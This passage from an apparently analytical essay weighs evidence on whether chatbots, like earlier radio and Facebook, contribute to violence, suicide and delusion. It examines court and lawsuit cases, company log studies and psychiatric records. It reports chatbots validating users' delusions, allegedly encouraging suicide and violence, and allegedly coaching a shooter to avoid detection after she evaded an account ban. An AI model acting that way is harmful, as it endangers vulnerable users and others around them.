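Germany in the 1930s offers a second test, because control of the radio changed hands suddenly. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares places with better and worse reception before and after the Nazis took over. While the democratic government controlled political news, the Nazis' popularity grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. Within five weeks of Hitler becoming chancellor in January 1933, the effect had reversed and radio was winning votes for the Nazis. The equipment and most of the listeners were the same, so the change in content is the most likely explanation.

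Under the dictatorship, radio propaganda also led ordinary people to commit antisemitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. This effect was strongest where antisemitism had historically been high. Where it had historically been low, the propaganda reduced such behaviour.

As with the petition signatures, the increase in action came mainly from people who were already sympathetic. But the German results also show that propaganda can backfire with other audiences. A national average would hide this because increases in some places would partly offset decreases in others.

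### Facebook and attacks on refugees

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. *Fanning the flames of hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) examines whether Facebook contributed to attacks on them. The data, described in an earlier version of the paper (Müller and Schwarz, 2019), cover 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. About two-thirds of the incidents were property damage, but there were also 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson.

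The researchers used the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, to measure hostility to refugees. They counted the posts about refugees on the page each week and estimated how many people in each municipality used it. In weeks with more posts about refugees, attacks increased most in the municipalities with the most users. Posts about other subjects, such as the European Union, did not predict attacks.

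This correlation alone could mean only that far-right areas react more strongly to news about refugees, with or without Facebook. To test this, Müller and Schwarz looked at nationwide Facebook outages caused by technical faults, and at local internet outages. If Facebook merely reflected people's anger, the pattern should have continued during the outages, but it disappeared. Outages did not reduce attacks except through their effect on social media use, so people being busy fixing their connections does not seem to explain the change.

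The outages are a clever test, but they provide little data. The nationwide outages affected only nine of the 111 weeks. The local ones affected a few hundred of almost 500,000 municipality-weeks (one municipality in one week). At the average rate of attacks, those few hundred would include only two or three incidents, so a handful of attacks could have changed the result of the local comparison. The 2019 version says that the outages "fully undo" the correlation, but the published abstract does not use that phrase.

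*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) provides some separate support, finding that a German law requiring platforms to delete illegal posts reduced anti-refugee crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. In Müller and Schwarz's account, hatred of refugees had many causes other than Facebook, but social media spread it and pushed some people to act on it.

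### How a private chatbot differs

Together, these natural experiments are good evidence that words can sometimes cause violence. But the conditions in all of them differed from those of a person talking alone with a chatbot.

RTLM's listeners knew that their neighbours were hearing the same broadcasts, which made it easier to act together. In Yanagizawa-Drott's data, militia violence barely increased as coverage grew from low levels, then rose sharply once the signal reached a large share of a village. The estimates are imprecise, but they fit the idea that people were more willing to join in when they expected others to. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) also calls for more attention to what people believe the public thinks, because those beliefs can encourage or discourage political violence.

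A private chatbot does not create a shared audience the way a broadcaster does. Two neighbours could both hear from their chatbots that a third is dangerous, and neither would know about the other's conversation. A chatbot that replies in public, as Grok does on X, is more like a broadcaster, and so is a swarm of fake accounts that makes a fringe view look popular.

RTLM also had the authority of the state. It told Hutus that the government wanted them to kill, that they could take their victims' property, and that anyone who refused might be killed as a traitor. Much of this was accurate information about the consequences they faced, so some people may have acted on it without hating Tutsis any more than before. A chatbot may seem knowledgeable, but it can't protect a user from the police or punish one who ignores it.

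In Rwanda, militias with weapons and roadblocks were ready to act on the broadcasts, and they recruited people who had not heard the station. If the broadcasts increased militia violence mostly through recruitment, as Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates suggest, they would probably have caused much less violence without these groups. A chatbot user can still look for a group online or try to recruit his friends, but he may also meet people who talk him out of it.

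The German Facebook study is the closest to present conditions in most democracies. The state prosecuted people who attacked refugees, so media can cause violence without official permission. But the AfD's page had a large audience that could see how many others shared its hostility. A chatbot that privately agrees with a user's hatred doesn't show him that other people share it.

But a chatbot has some advantages over radio and Facebook. It can answer the user's doubts, remember his grievance and return to it for months. It can also help him make a plan and commit to it, which worked well in the petition experiments. Nobody has tested whether these advantages make up for the lack of a crowd.

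Beliefs matter most for acts that a person can carry out alone. Someone can stop taking medicine, harm himself or attack a relative without other people's help or approval.

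## What do the documented cases show?

Most of the people in the best-known cases acted alone. Each case raises the same questions: who introduced the harmful idea, what the AI system added to it, whether the system supplied a motive or the means, and what else could explain the act.

In the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a judge examined the chat logs and published his findings. Most of the other logs come from lawsuits, in which the bereaved family's lawyers quote the most damaging messages and the company's lawyers quote the most responsible ones.

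| Case | Harm | Evidence about the AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Jaswant Singh Chail, 2021 | Went to Windsor Castle to kill the Queen | Findings by a criminal court |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg, 2025 | Killed his mother and himself | Chats he posted online, press reports, allegations in a lawsuit |
| Jonathan Gavalas, 2025 | Killed himself | Allegations in a lawsuit |
| Jesse Van Rootselaar, 2026 | Killed eight people and herself | Allegations in lawsuits, with quoted chats |
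| Adam Raine, 2025 | Killed himself | Allegations in a lawsuit, with quoted chats |
| Unnamed man, reported in 2025 | Poisoned himself by accident | Doctors' case report, without the chat log |

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found Chail, a 19-year-old, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842. The judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence before sentencing him. *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023) describes Chail's conversations with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika.

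Chail had the idea and the crossbow before he started talking to Sarai. He told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre in Amritsar, where troops under British command killed hundreds of unarmed Indians. That spring he applied for police and military jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. Chail may have rewritten parts of his journal to fit a story, but these dates don't depend on the journal.

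Sarai, the chatbot, mostly added approval and company. Chail wrote that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, the chatbot said it did not think so. Three days before the attack, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could. Sarai was also the first to suggest romantic role play, but Chail brought up meeting after death. On Christmas Eve, Sarai agreed that they would be united in death. He later told a psychiatrist that this prospect had been quite a big motivating factor.

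The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, but two of them thought the chatbot might have strengthened his intention. One, who treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, said that a lonely and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. The other, the prosecution's expert, said the chatbot may have reinforced what he already intended. But Chail had seen or imagined encouraging figures since childhood, and by December he thought Sarai was one of them, so he might have felt encouraged even without the chatbot.

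Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the attack, but that the idea of killing the Queen "was not itself a product of mental illness". He did not find that Sarai had caused the attempt, but he accepted that one of its messages had helped to end it. In that message, sent on 11 December, Sarai told Chail that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, decided he was not a killer and gave himself up.

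A chatbot that goes along with its user can evidently push him in both directions within two weeks. Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting in hospital, and a further five years on licence.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former marketing executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. The medical examiners' rulings of homicide and suicide are undisputed, but ChatGPT's role is much less settled because Soelberg's death ruled out a criminal trial. The public evidence is mainly the conversations with ChatGPT that he posted on Instagram and YouTube, which journalists examined, and a lawsuit that Adams's estate filed against OpenAI in December 2025.

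Soelberg believed people were conspiring against him. When he told ChatGPT that a vodka bottle's new packaging meant someone was trying to poison him, it replied that the packaging fitted a covert attempt to kill him. It also told him his risk of being delusional was "near zero". He said his mother had tried to drug him through his car's air vents, and the chatbot wrote as though it believed him.

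In these exchanges ChatGPT amplified suspicions that Soelberg supplied. In another, it seems to have supplied the meaning of hidden messages he already believed in. He asked it to check a receipt from a Chinese restaurant for such messages, and it told him that symbols on the receipt referred to his mother and a demon. It also reportedly suggested ways for him to test whether his mother was a spy.

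The estate's lawyers say ChatGPT accepted "every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking and built a universe out of it. Even the people suing OpenAI, then, describe the first ideas as his. He needed no technical help to carry out the killing, so if the chatbot contributed, it did so by strengthening a motive.

His illness could explain the killing without ChatGPT. From 2018 on, police reports described his heavy drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts. Some people with delusions of persecution attacked relatives long before chatbots existed. The chats he made public contain no discussion of killing his mother. The estate says OpenAI has declined to hand over the full history, which might show what he discussed with ChatGPT in the days before the killing.

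### Jonathan Gavalas's missions

In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. According to the complaint, Jonathan began using Google's Gemini for ordinary tasks in August 2025 and within weeks came to believe that it was a conscious being and his wife. The complaint alleges that Gemini sent him on missions, and that for one of them he went armed to the area around Miami's airport to intercept and destroy a truck, which never came. Gemini then allegedly encouraged him to kill himself so that they could be together, and he died in early October.

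If this account is accurate, Gemini did much more than agree with Jonathan. He had asked it for help with things like shopping or travel, so both the plan to ambush a truck and the reason for it would have come from the chatbot. According to the complaint, Jonathan also asked at one point whether they were playing a role-playing game, and Gemini told him they were not.

The account comes from one side, and a few quoted messages can't show how the story started or how much of it Jonathan wrote. He might have been developing a psychotic illness that led him to treat fiction as instructions. Google said that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The account and Google's statement could both be true, since a chatbot can give someone a hotline number and later return to the story.

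### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, wounded 27 people and killed herself.

OpenAI had closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack. Its software had flagged her conversations about gun violence and passed them to human reviewers, but the company did not tell the police. Survivors, victims' relatives and British Columbia have since sued, alleging that OpenAI's investigators recommended reporting her and that the company twice rejected the recommendation. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the reviewers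 did not identify "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold at the time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for the failure to alert police.

Van Rootselaar signed in with another account. Her conversations on it became public in December 2026, when Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant, filed an amended complaint quoting them. According to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), the complaint alleges that she told ChatGPT why she had lost the first account, and that it coached her on avoiding detection, gave her practical help with the attack, and sent her its last message on the day of the shooting.

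If the quotations are fair, ChatGPT supplied means and may also have strengthened her motive. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told her that a high enough death toll would make her "infamous" and "worshipped". It also wrote stories in which she was the killer, some of them addressed to her as "you". CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports from the court documents that she had played out the school attack dozens of times in these exchanges. Repeatedly reading about herself as a successful killer could have made an attack easier to imagine, although writing violent stories doesn't make most people violent.

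There is little sign that the idea came from the chatbot. Stacey's own lawyers say Van Rootselaar repeatedly asked for the stories (Canadian Press, *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges*, 2026).

The two sides describe the conversations very differently. When Van Rootselaar said she also planned to attack a shopping mall, ChatGPT allegedly replied that it was "not turning you in". OpenAI says the complete conversation shows ChatGPT refusing to engage and imploring her "to get help immediately". It told the court that ChatGPT had declined more than 1,800 of her prompts and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also says that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

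Taken at face value, those figures mean that ChatGPT refused about 18% of her messages. That is a lot of refusals, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT answered the rest, many of which were presumably harmless. A few harmful answers could still have mattered more than all the refusals, especially if she kept asking until she got one. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, according to the company, she also complained about the newer versions of ChatGPT after a series of cautious answers. That suggests the safeguards sometimes worked but didn't stop her from using ChatGPT.

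ABC News reports that American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington State with conspiracy. They say that she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice, agreed to livestream the attack, and did not call the police even after learning of the first two killings. If the prosecutors are right, a person was giving Van Rootselaar the kind of encouragement that the lawsuits attribute to ChatGPT, and it would be very hard to separate the two influences. Police had also visited Van Rootselaar's family home several times over concerns about mental health.

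Some coverage overstates the evidence. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) says the documents "show" ChatGPT encouraged and helped facilitate the shooting. The quoted messages may well be genuine, but the plaintiffs selected them, and no court has ruled on whether they contributed to the killings. A hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss the lawsuits is due in February 2027.

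### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him practical help, so their case concerns both whether it influenced his decision and whether it helped him carry it out.

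OpenAI replied that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. By that account, he already had the idea, and his parents' main complaint is about how the chatbot responded to it. They say ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as he did. That number is hard to interpret, because a message urging him to call a suicide helpline also counts as a mention. They also allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from talking to his family, which is more serious because his family were the people most likely to have stopped him.

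### A case of bromide poisoning

The man in the remaining case did not want to harm anyone. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations. The bromide level in his blood was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered after about three weeks in hospital.

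The patient already wanted to avoid chloride, but ChatGPT may have given him the idea of using bromide instead. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so an answer suggesting it could have been chemically correct but dangerous as dietary advice. His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that the context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know, as a doctor probably would have.

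He may have read about bromide elsewhere or ignored a warning, but of all these cases, this one needs the fewest additional explanations. He didn't need a grievance, an accomplice or months of encouragement, because he thought he was improving his health. His paranoia also came from the bromide, not from a chatbot agreeing with him. Doctors who looked only at his delusion would have had no reason to suspect that an answer about salt had started it.

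### Two collections of attack plots

Two organisations have collected cases more systematically. In *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, analyses twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in which the plotters used chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases worldwide, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The count includes both terrorism and mass violence without a political motive.

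Both collections focus on operational help. ICCT deliberately excluded the use of AI for propaganda and looked at its use in preparing attacks, while Tech Against Terrorism counts cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". This focus makes sense for organisations that want to stop attacks, but we can learn very little about motive from their totals. Soelberg's conversations about poison and spies would not obviously qualify for either list. Neither list would include a man whom a chatbot had persuaded to attack his neighbour, unless he also asked it how to carry out the attack.

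The documented cases also over-represent people who had made up their minds, because someone who asks a chatbot to help plan an attack usually already has a target and a reason. The clearest example comes from a research project that ICCT cites, in which members of the jihadist group Boko Haram described using chatbots to improve their operations. They had joined the group long before they used chatbots.

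The count of more than 70 deaths "linked to" AI includes any death in which the attacker used an AI tool, even if the same information was available through a search engine, so it also doesn't show that AI caused them. A few large attacks could account for much of the total, since Van Rootselaar alone killed eight people. In an analysis that discusses three earlier cases, GNET found that none of the cases public at the time appeared to involve capabilities that would have been hard to get by other means.

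That finding may not hold for newer models. In Tech Against Terrorism's own test of 27 models, about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker more usable help than they could easily find through a web search. But the test did not measure whether real attackers had needed such help.

Using a chatbot to plan an attack may also strengthen the attacker's motive. ASIS International describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three female classmates in May 2025. A manifesto sets out the reasons for an attack, and months of improving the wording could have made those reasons more convincing to the boy himself. Alternatively, he may already have been certain and wanted only help with the wording.

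### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, the person seems to have brought the idea. Chail had his plan before he started using a chatbot, Van Rootselaar asked for violent stories, and Raine reportedly had suicidal thoughts years earlier. The chatbots added agreement, detail and company, as one would expect if the loop of suspicion and agreement in long conversations matters outside the laboratory. The chatbot is most likely to have supplied the idea in the cases of Gavalas and the man with bromide poisoning, but the Gavalas case rests on a plaintiff's allegations and the bromide case has no chat log.

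A person who brings a harmful idea to a chatbot may not be certain to act on it. Chail had thought about attacking the royal family since childhood without doing so, and many people have violent or suicidal thoughts that pass. A chatbot could lead such a person to act when he otherwise would not have, even though the idea was entirely his own. None of the cases can show that this happened, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the chatbot.

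Another common feature is that the chatbots appear to have both encouraged and discouraged the same person. Sarai told Chail to live and also reassured him about his timing. Google and OpenAI say their chatbots repeatedly recommended professional help to people who later died. Counting good and bad messages would not settle these cases, because a warning that the user has learned to ignore may have no effect, while a single sentence of approval at the wrong moment could have a large one. A discouraging message can also have a large effect, as Chail's account of his surrender suggests.

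Nearly all of them also had serious problems before any chatbot was involved. Chail was isolated and depressed, and Soelberg had attempted suicide. Illness or distress is therefore a plausible explanation for what they did, but the chatbots may still have contributed, because the same vulnerability could have made these people unusually easy to influence.

### Which cases become known

A case usually enters the record only if someone dies or the police make an arrest, and the conversations then come to light. Soelberg posted his own conversations. In the Tumbler Ridge case, British Columbia's attorney general said when announcing the province's lawsuit that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, September 2026). The company also tried in court to keep the logs secret and lost (Global News,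 *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, 2026). Without the lawsuits, the public might know that OpenAI had closed the shooter's account but little about what was in it.

This selection makes chatbots look more dangerous in some ways. If a chatbot talks a user out of an attack, there is normally no crime to investigate and nobody has a reason to read the log. People know about Sarai's message to Chail only because he went to the castle. Lawyers and journalists also choose the most shocking exchanges, which may be a tiny part of months of conversation. As more people use chatbots, police will find more attackers with chat histories, even if the chatbots didn't influence them.

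The record may also miss many harms. Some people delete their conversations or run a model on their own computer, and a grieving family may never think to look. Recommendation algorithms are even harder to connect to an act, because they leave no transcript, only a long list of posts that the person may not have noticed. A shortage of named cases involving algorithms is therefore weak evidence that they do less harm than chatbots.

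Harm from bad medical advice is probably the easiest to miss. The man who ate bromide had such an unusual illness that his doctors looked for its source. If a woman stops taking blood pressure tablets on a chatbot's advice and has a stroke a year later, the stroke will look like thousands of others, and her doctor may never ask where she got the idea to stop.

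## How common is the harm?

Researchers can't calculate a rate of harm from the documented cases, but AI companies can search all the conversations in their own logs, and hospitals can count how many of their patients mention chatbots. Neither can tell what the same people would have done without a chatbot.

### What the companies found in their logs

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It reports that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these rates into about 560,000 and 1.2 million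 people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million. At the same rates, that would be about 630,000 and 1.35 million people.

OpenAI got the rates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, consulting clinicians about the guides, and searching for conversations that matched. It called the rates initial estimates and warned that small differences in method could change them a lot.

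Rare conditions are hard to count because even a very accurate detector can flag more healthy people than ill ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. If the detector catches 3 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the other 9,996, it will report 7 in 10,000, or 0.07%. More than half of those flags would be false alarms, even though the detector classified 99.95% of users correctly.

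A weekly rate also doesn't give a yearly total. The total for the year is close to 560,000 if the same people show signs every week, but in the millions if they are mostly different people each week.

OpenAI added that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by an estimated 65 to 80%. But it did not publish the share of answers in ordinary use that were still unsatisfactory, so outsiders can't work out how many distressed users got a reply that might have made things worse.

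Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published a study that comes closer to measuring harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated how far each remaining conversation could distort the user's picture of reality, from "none" to "severe". A severe rating meant, for example, that Claude had confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact.

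About 0.076% of conversations, or 1 in 1,300, got a severe rating. Roughly 720 conversations, or 0.048%, showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. Some of these users ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. The researchers consider 0.048% a lower bound because people rarely come back to tell a chatbot what they did next.

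Claude most often validated a false belief the user already held, and the user then built on that validation. It seldom invented the belief itself. Sharma and colleagues also looked for users who let Claude make moral judgements for them, for instance by asking it to decide whether a partner was abusive. Severe cases made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations, but the researchers found no clear sign that anyone had ended up with a judgement at odds with their own values.

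The filter removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the study provides almost no evidence about people planning violence. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. Because fewer than one conversation in 1,000 is severe, a few such disagreements could change the rate of severe cases considerably.

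Claude's users may not be typical either. About 40% of the conversations were about software, where the risk was very low. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. A chatbot used mainly for companionship could have a much higher rate of such conversations.

The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If severe conversations happened at random, someone who had 100 conversations would have about a 7% chance of at least one. But they are probably concentrated among some users. Someone who thinks his colleagues are spying on him may have one every night, while most people never do.

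### Psychiatric records

Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including likely misspellings. The notes covered September 2022 to June 2025. In 38 patients, or 0.07%, chatbot use seemed to have done some harm, and for 11 of them the main problem was delusions.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that these cases are only a small part of the total, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. He also thinks such notes increased over time partly because staff became more aware of the issue. The number of notes could therefore rise even if the number of affected patients stayed the same.

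Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, ran a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 people who received mental health care, they found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and had brought on new symptoms in only three previously healthy people.

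Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% converges with OpenAI's finding that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the first figure is a share of patients over more than three years and the second is a share of messages. The Vanderbilt patients include everyone treated for any mental health problem, so the rate among people with psychosis must be higher.

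Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI for ordinary things such as recipes. People may be especially easy to influence when an illness is beginning and they have not yet learned to distrust some of their own thoughts. Doctors may also ask new patients more questions about recent events. A first psychotic episode doesn't mean that someone was well before, since 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication.

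Previous mental illness was much less common in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which collected 185 reports of harm through a survey. Only 32.4% of the reports mentioned earlier mental illness, and 44.9% described what seemed to be a new one. This is probably because hospital records cover people who are already in treatment, while a survey can reach people who have never seen a psychiatrist, or whose families don't know that they have. Because people chose whether to report, the survey can't show how common the harm is.

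### Why these are not rates of harm caused by AI

People already in crisis use ChatGPT, partly because it is free and available at any hour, so their presence among its users doesn't show that it caused their distress. In US government surveys, about 1.4% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. This annual figure can't be converted directly into a weekly rate for ChatGPT's users, who live all over the world, but it suggests that OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% would be unsurprising even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

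Psychosis gives a similar result. In wealthy countries, very roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, about 250,000 of a billion chatbot users would develop one each year even if chatbots played no part, and many of them would talk to a chatbot while becoming ill.

The harm that AI causes is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it:

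harm caused by AI = harm with AI − harm without AI

The companies and hospitals have measured only parts of the first term. A single case often can't be divided among its causes either. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* treats the chatbot as one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour and treatment, not as the main cause of the psychosis. It would be wrong either to count that patient as a whole case of AI harm or to leave the patient out.

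The difference could be negative for some groups. In the Danish records, 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 38 seemed to have been harmed. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* accepts that many of the benefits are real, but warns that a minority of users drift towards delusion or crisis over days or weeks. The two numbers in the Danish study don't cancel out, because a psychotic relapse matters more than feeling less lonely for an evening, but counting only the harms would overstate the net harm.

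### An illustrative estimate for violence

OpenAI's October 2025 figures don't cover violence towards other people, which is harder to count. As OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out, people talk about violence in fictional, historical and political ways as well as dangerous ones. A rough calculation can still show which unknowns matter most. Every input below is an assumption:

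1. A billion people use chatbots.
2. One in 1,000 of them raises a violent or extremist grievance during a year, which makes a million people.
3. One in 30 of those gets a reply that reinforces the grievance, which makes about 33,000.
4. One in 10,000 of those commits a violent act because of the reply, which makes about three acts a year.

Changing the last figure to one in 1,000 gives 33 acts a year, and changing it to one in a million gives one act every 30 years.

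The one in 30 matches the share of high-risk responses from mainstream chatbots in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, but those were responses to researchers' test prompts. The share for real users could easily be several times higher or lower, and so could the share of users who raise a grievance. The last input is a much larger source of error, because nobody has measured it and it could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

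The documented cases give a rough upper limit on how many of the 33,000 become violent. If one in ten did, there would be 3,300 extra attacks a year, and police and journalists would probably have noticed far more attackers with incriminating chat logs than the few dozen in public collections. But the cases don't show whether the rate is closer to one in 1,000 or one in a million, because investigators may never read the relevant logs.

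The estimate also leaves out suicide and bad medical advice, which a larger share of people may act on.

### Would national statistics reveal it?

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so a large effect on violence or mental illness might appear in national statistics after that date. Terrorism figures show no obvious sign of one. Europol's count of terrorist attacks in the European Union rose from 28 in 2022 to 120 in 2023, largely because of separatists in France, then fell to 45 by 2025 while chatbot use grew quickly.

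But these figures could hide a serious effect. If about 50 attacks happen in a typical year, chance alone can make two years differ by about 20, so chatbots would have to increase attacks by about 40% before a comparison of two years could detect it. The real totals vary by even more than chance would produce, so the comparison would miss 3 extra attacks a year worldwide, or even 33.

Homicide is far more common, so chance matters less. In a country with 20,000 homicides a year, chance would explain a difference of only about 2% between two years. Other causes change the number much more. In the United States, murders fell by more than a tenth in 2023 and again in 2024, according to the FBI. That is good evidence against a huge wave of killings caused by chatbots, but a few dozen extra murders would be too few to notice in a fall of thousands.

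Psychiatric admissions depend on how many beds a hospital has and how readily it admits people, so new diagnoses of psychosis are a better measure. At a rate of 25 new diagnoses per 100,000 people a year, a country of six million would have about 1,500 a year. Chance alone could make two years differ by about 110 cases, or 7%. A 5% increase could therefore go unnoticed, even though the same increase among a billion users would mean 12,500 more people with psychosis every year.

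Larger datasets would reduce the role of chance, but researchers would still need a similar group of people without chatbots for comparison. Yanagizawa-Drott could compare Rwandan villages that received a radio signal with similar ones that didn't. Chatbots reached most countries almost at once, and people who avoid them differ from people who use them. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, but far fewer people used it then, and four weeks is too short to detect a change in something as rare as murder.

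### Another panic about new media?

In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a US Senate subcommittee that comic books contributed to juvenile delinquency. Much of his evidence came from troubled young patients who read comics, but most American children read comics at the time. Publishers soon adopted a strict code, and decades later a historian found that Wertham had altered some of his evidence. It would be a similar mistake to blame ChatGPT for an attack just because the attacker reportedly used it, since a billion people now use chatbots.

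The long history of delusions about machines, radio and television also supports the sceptics. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* adds that reports of delusions about the internet increased as it spread, but suggests that chatbots may be easier to incorporate into a delusion because they converse like a person. Unlike the earlier technologies, a chatbot can also agree with a user's delusion.

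Some old fears about media had some basis, however. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, the authorities in Leipzig banned it because they feared that readers would imitate the hero's suicide. The evidence was mostly anecdotal, but two centuries later the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides in the United States rose after newspapers reported a suicide on the front page, and many later studies have supported his finding.

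Phillips could detect this effect because suicides are common enough to count month by month and newspaper stories have known publication dates. Private conversations with chatbots happen all the time, so there is usually no before and after to compare. The nearest equivalent is a sudden change to a popular model, like the sycophantic update to ChatGPT in April 2025, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

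The sceptics are therefore right that alarming stories are poor evidence of a common harm, and the population figures are some evidence against a large one. There is much less evidence against a rare harm. If a chatbot gave each user a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing something terrible, almost nobody would have a reason to stop using it, but a company with a billion users would still contribute to about a thousand such acts every year.

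## Who is responsible when a person acts on an AI's words?

A company can contribute to a harmful act without being to blame for it. If a man buys a kitchen knife and stabs his brother with it, the shop contributed, but hardly anyone would hold the shop responsible, because the man chose to use the knife that way. AI companies can make the same argument about people who act on a chatbot's words.

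### The person who acts

The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this argument its best-known form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). If someone throws a lit cigarette into dry bracken and a breeze spreads the flames to a forest, that person caused the forest fire, even though the fire also needed the breeze. But if the flames were dying out and a stranger deliberately poured petrol on them, Hart and Honoré say the stranger caused the fire. Lawyers call the stranger's action an intervening act.

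The argument rests on three premises:

- The person who did the harm acted freely.
- He knew the relevant facts and meant to do what he did.
- A free and informed act makes the person who does it the cause of the harm, and everything earlier is only background.

On this view, an employee who assaults his manager after weeks of agreement from a chatbot is the only cause of the assault. But Hart and Honoré treated persuasion as a special case. Someone who talks another person into a crime gives him a reason to commit it, and the law can hold both of them responsible. A chatbot that supplies a motive is therefore less like the shop than a chatbot that supplies only the means.

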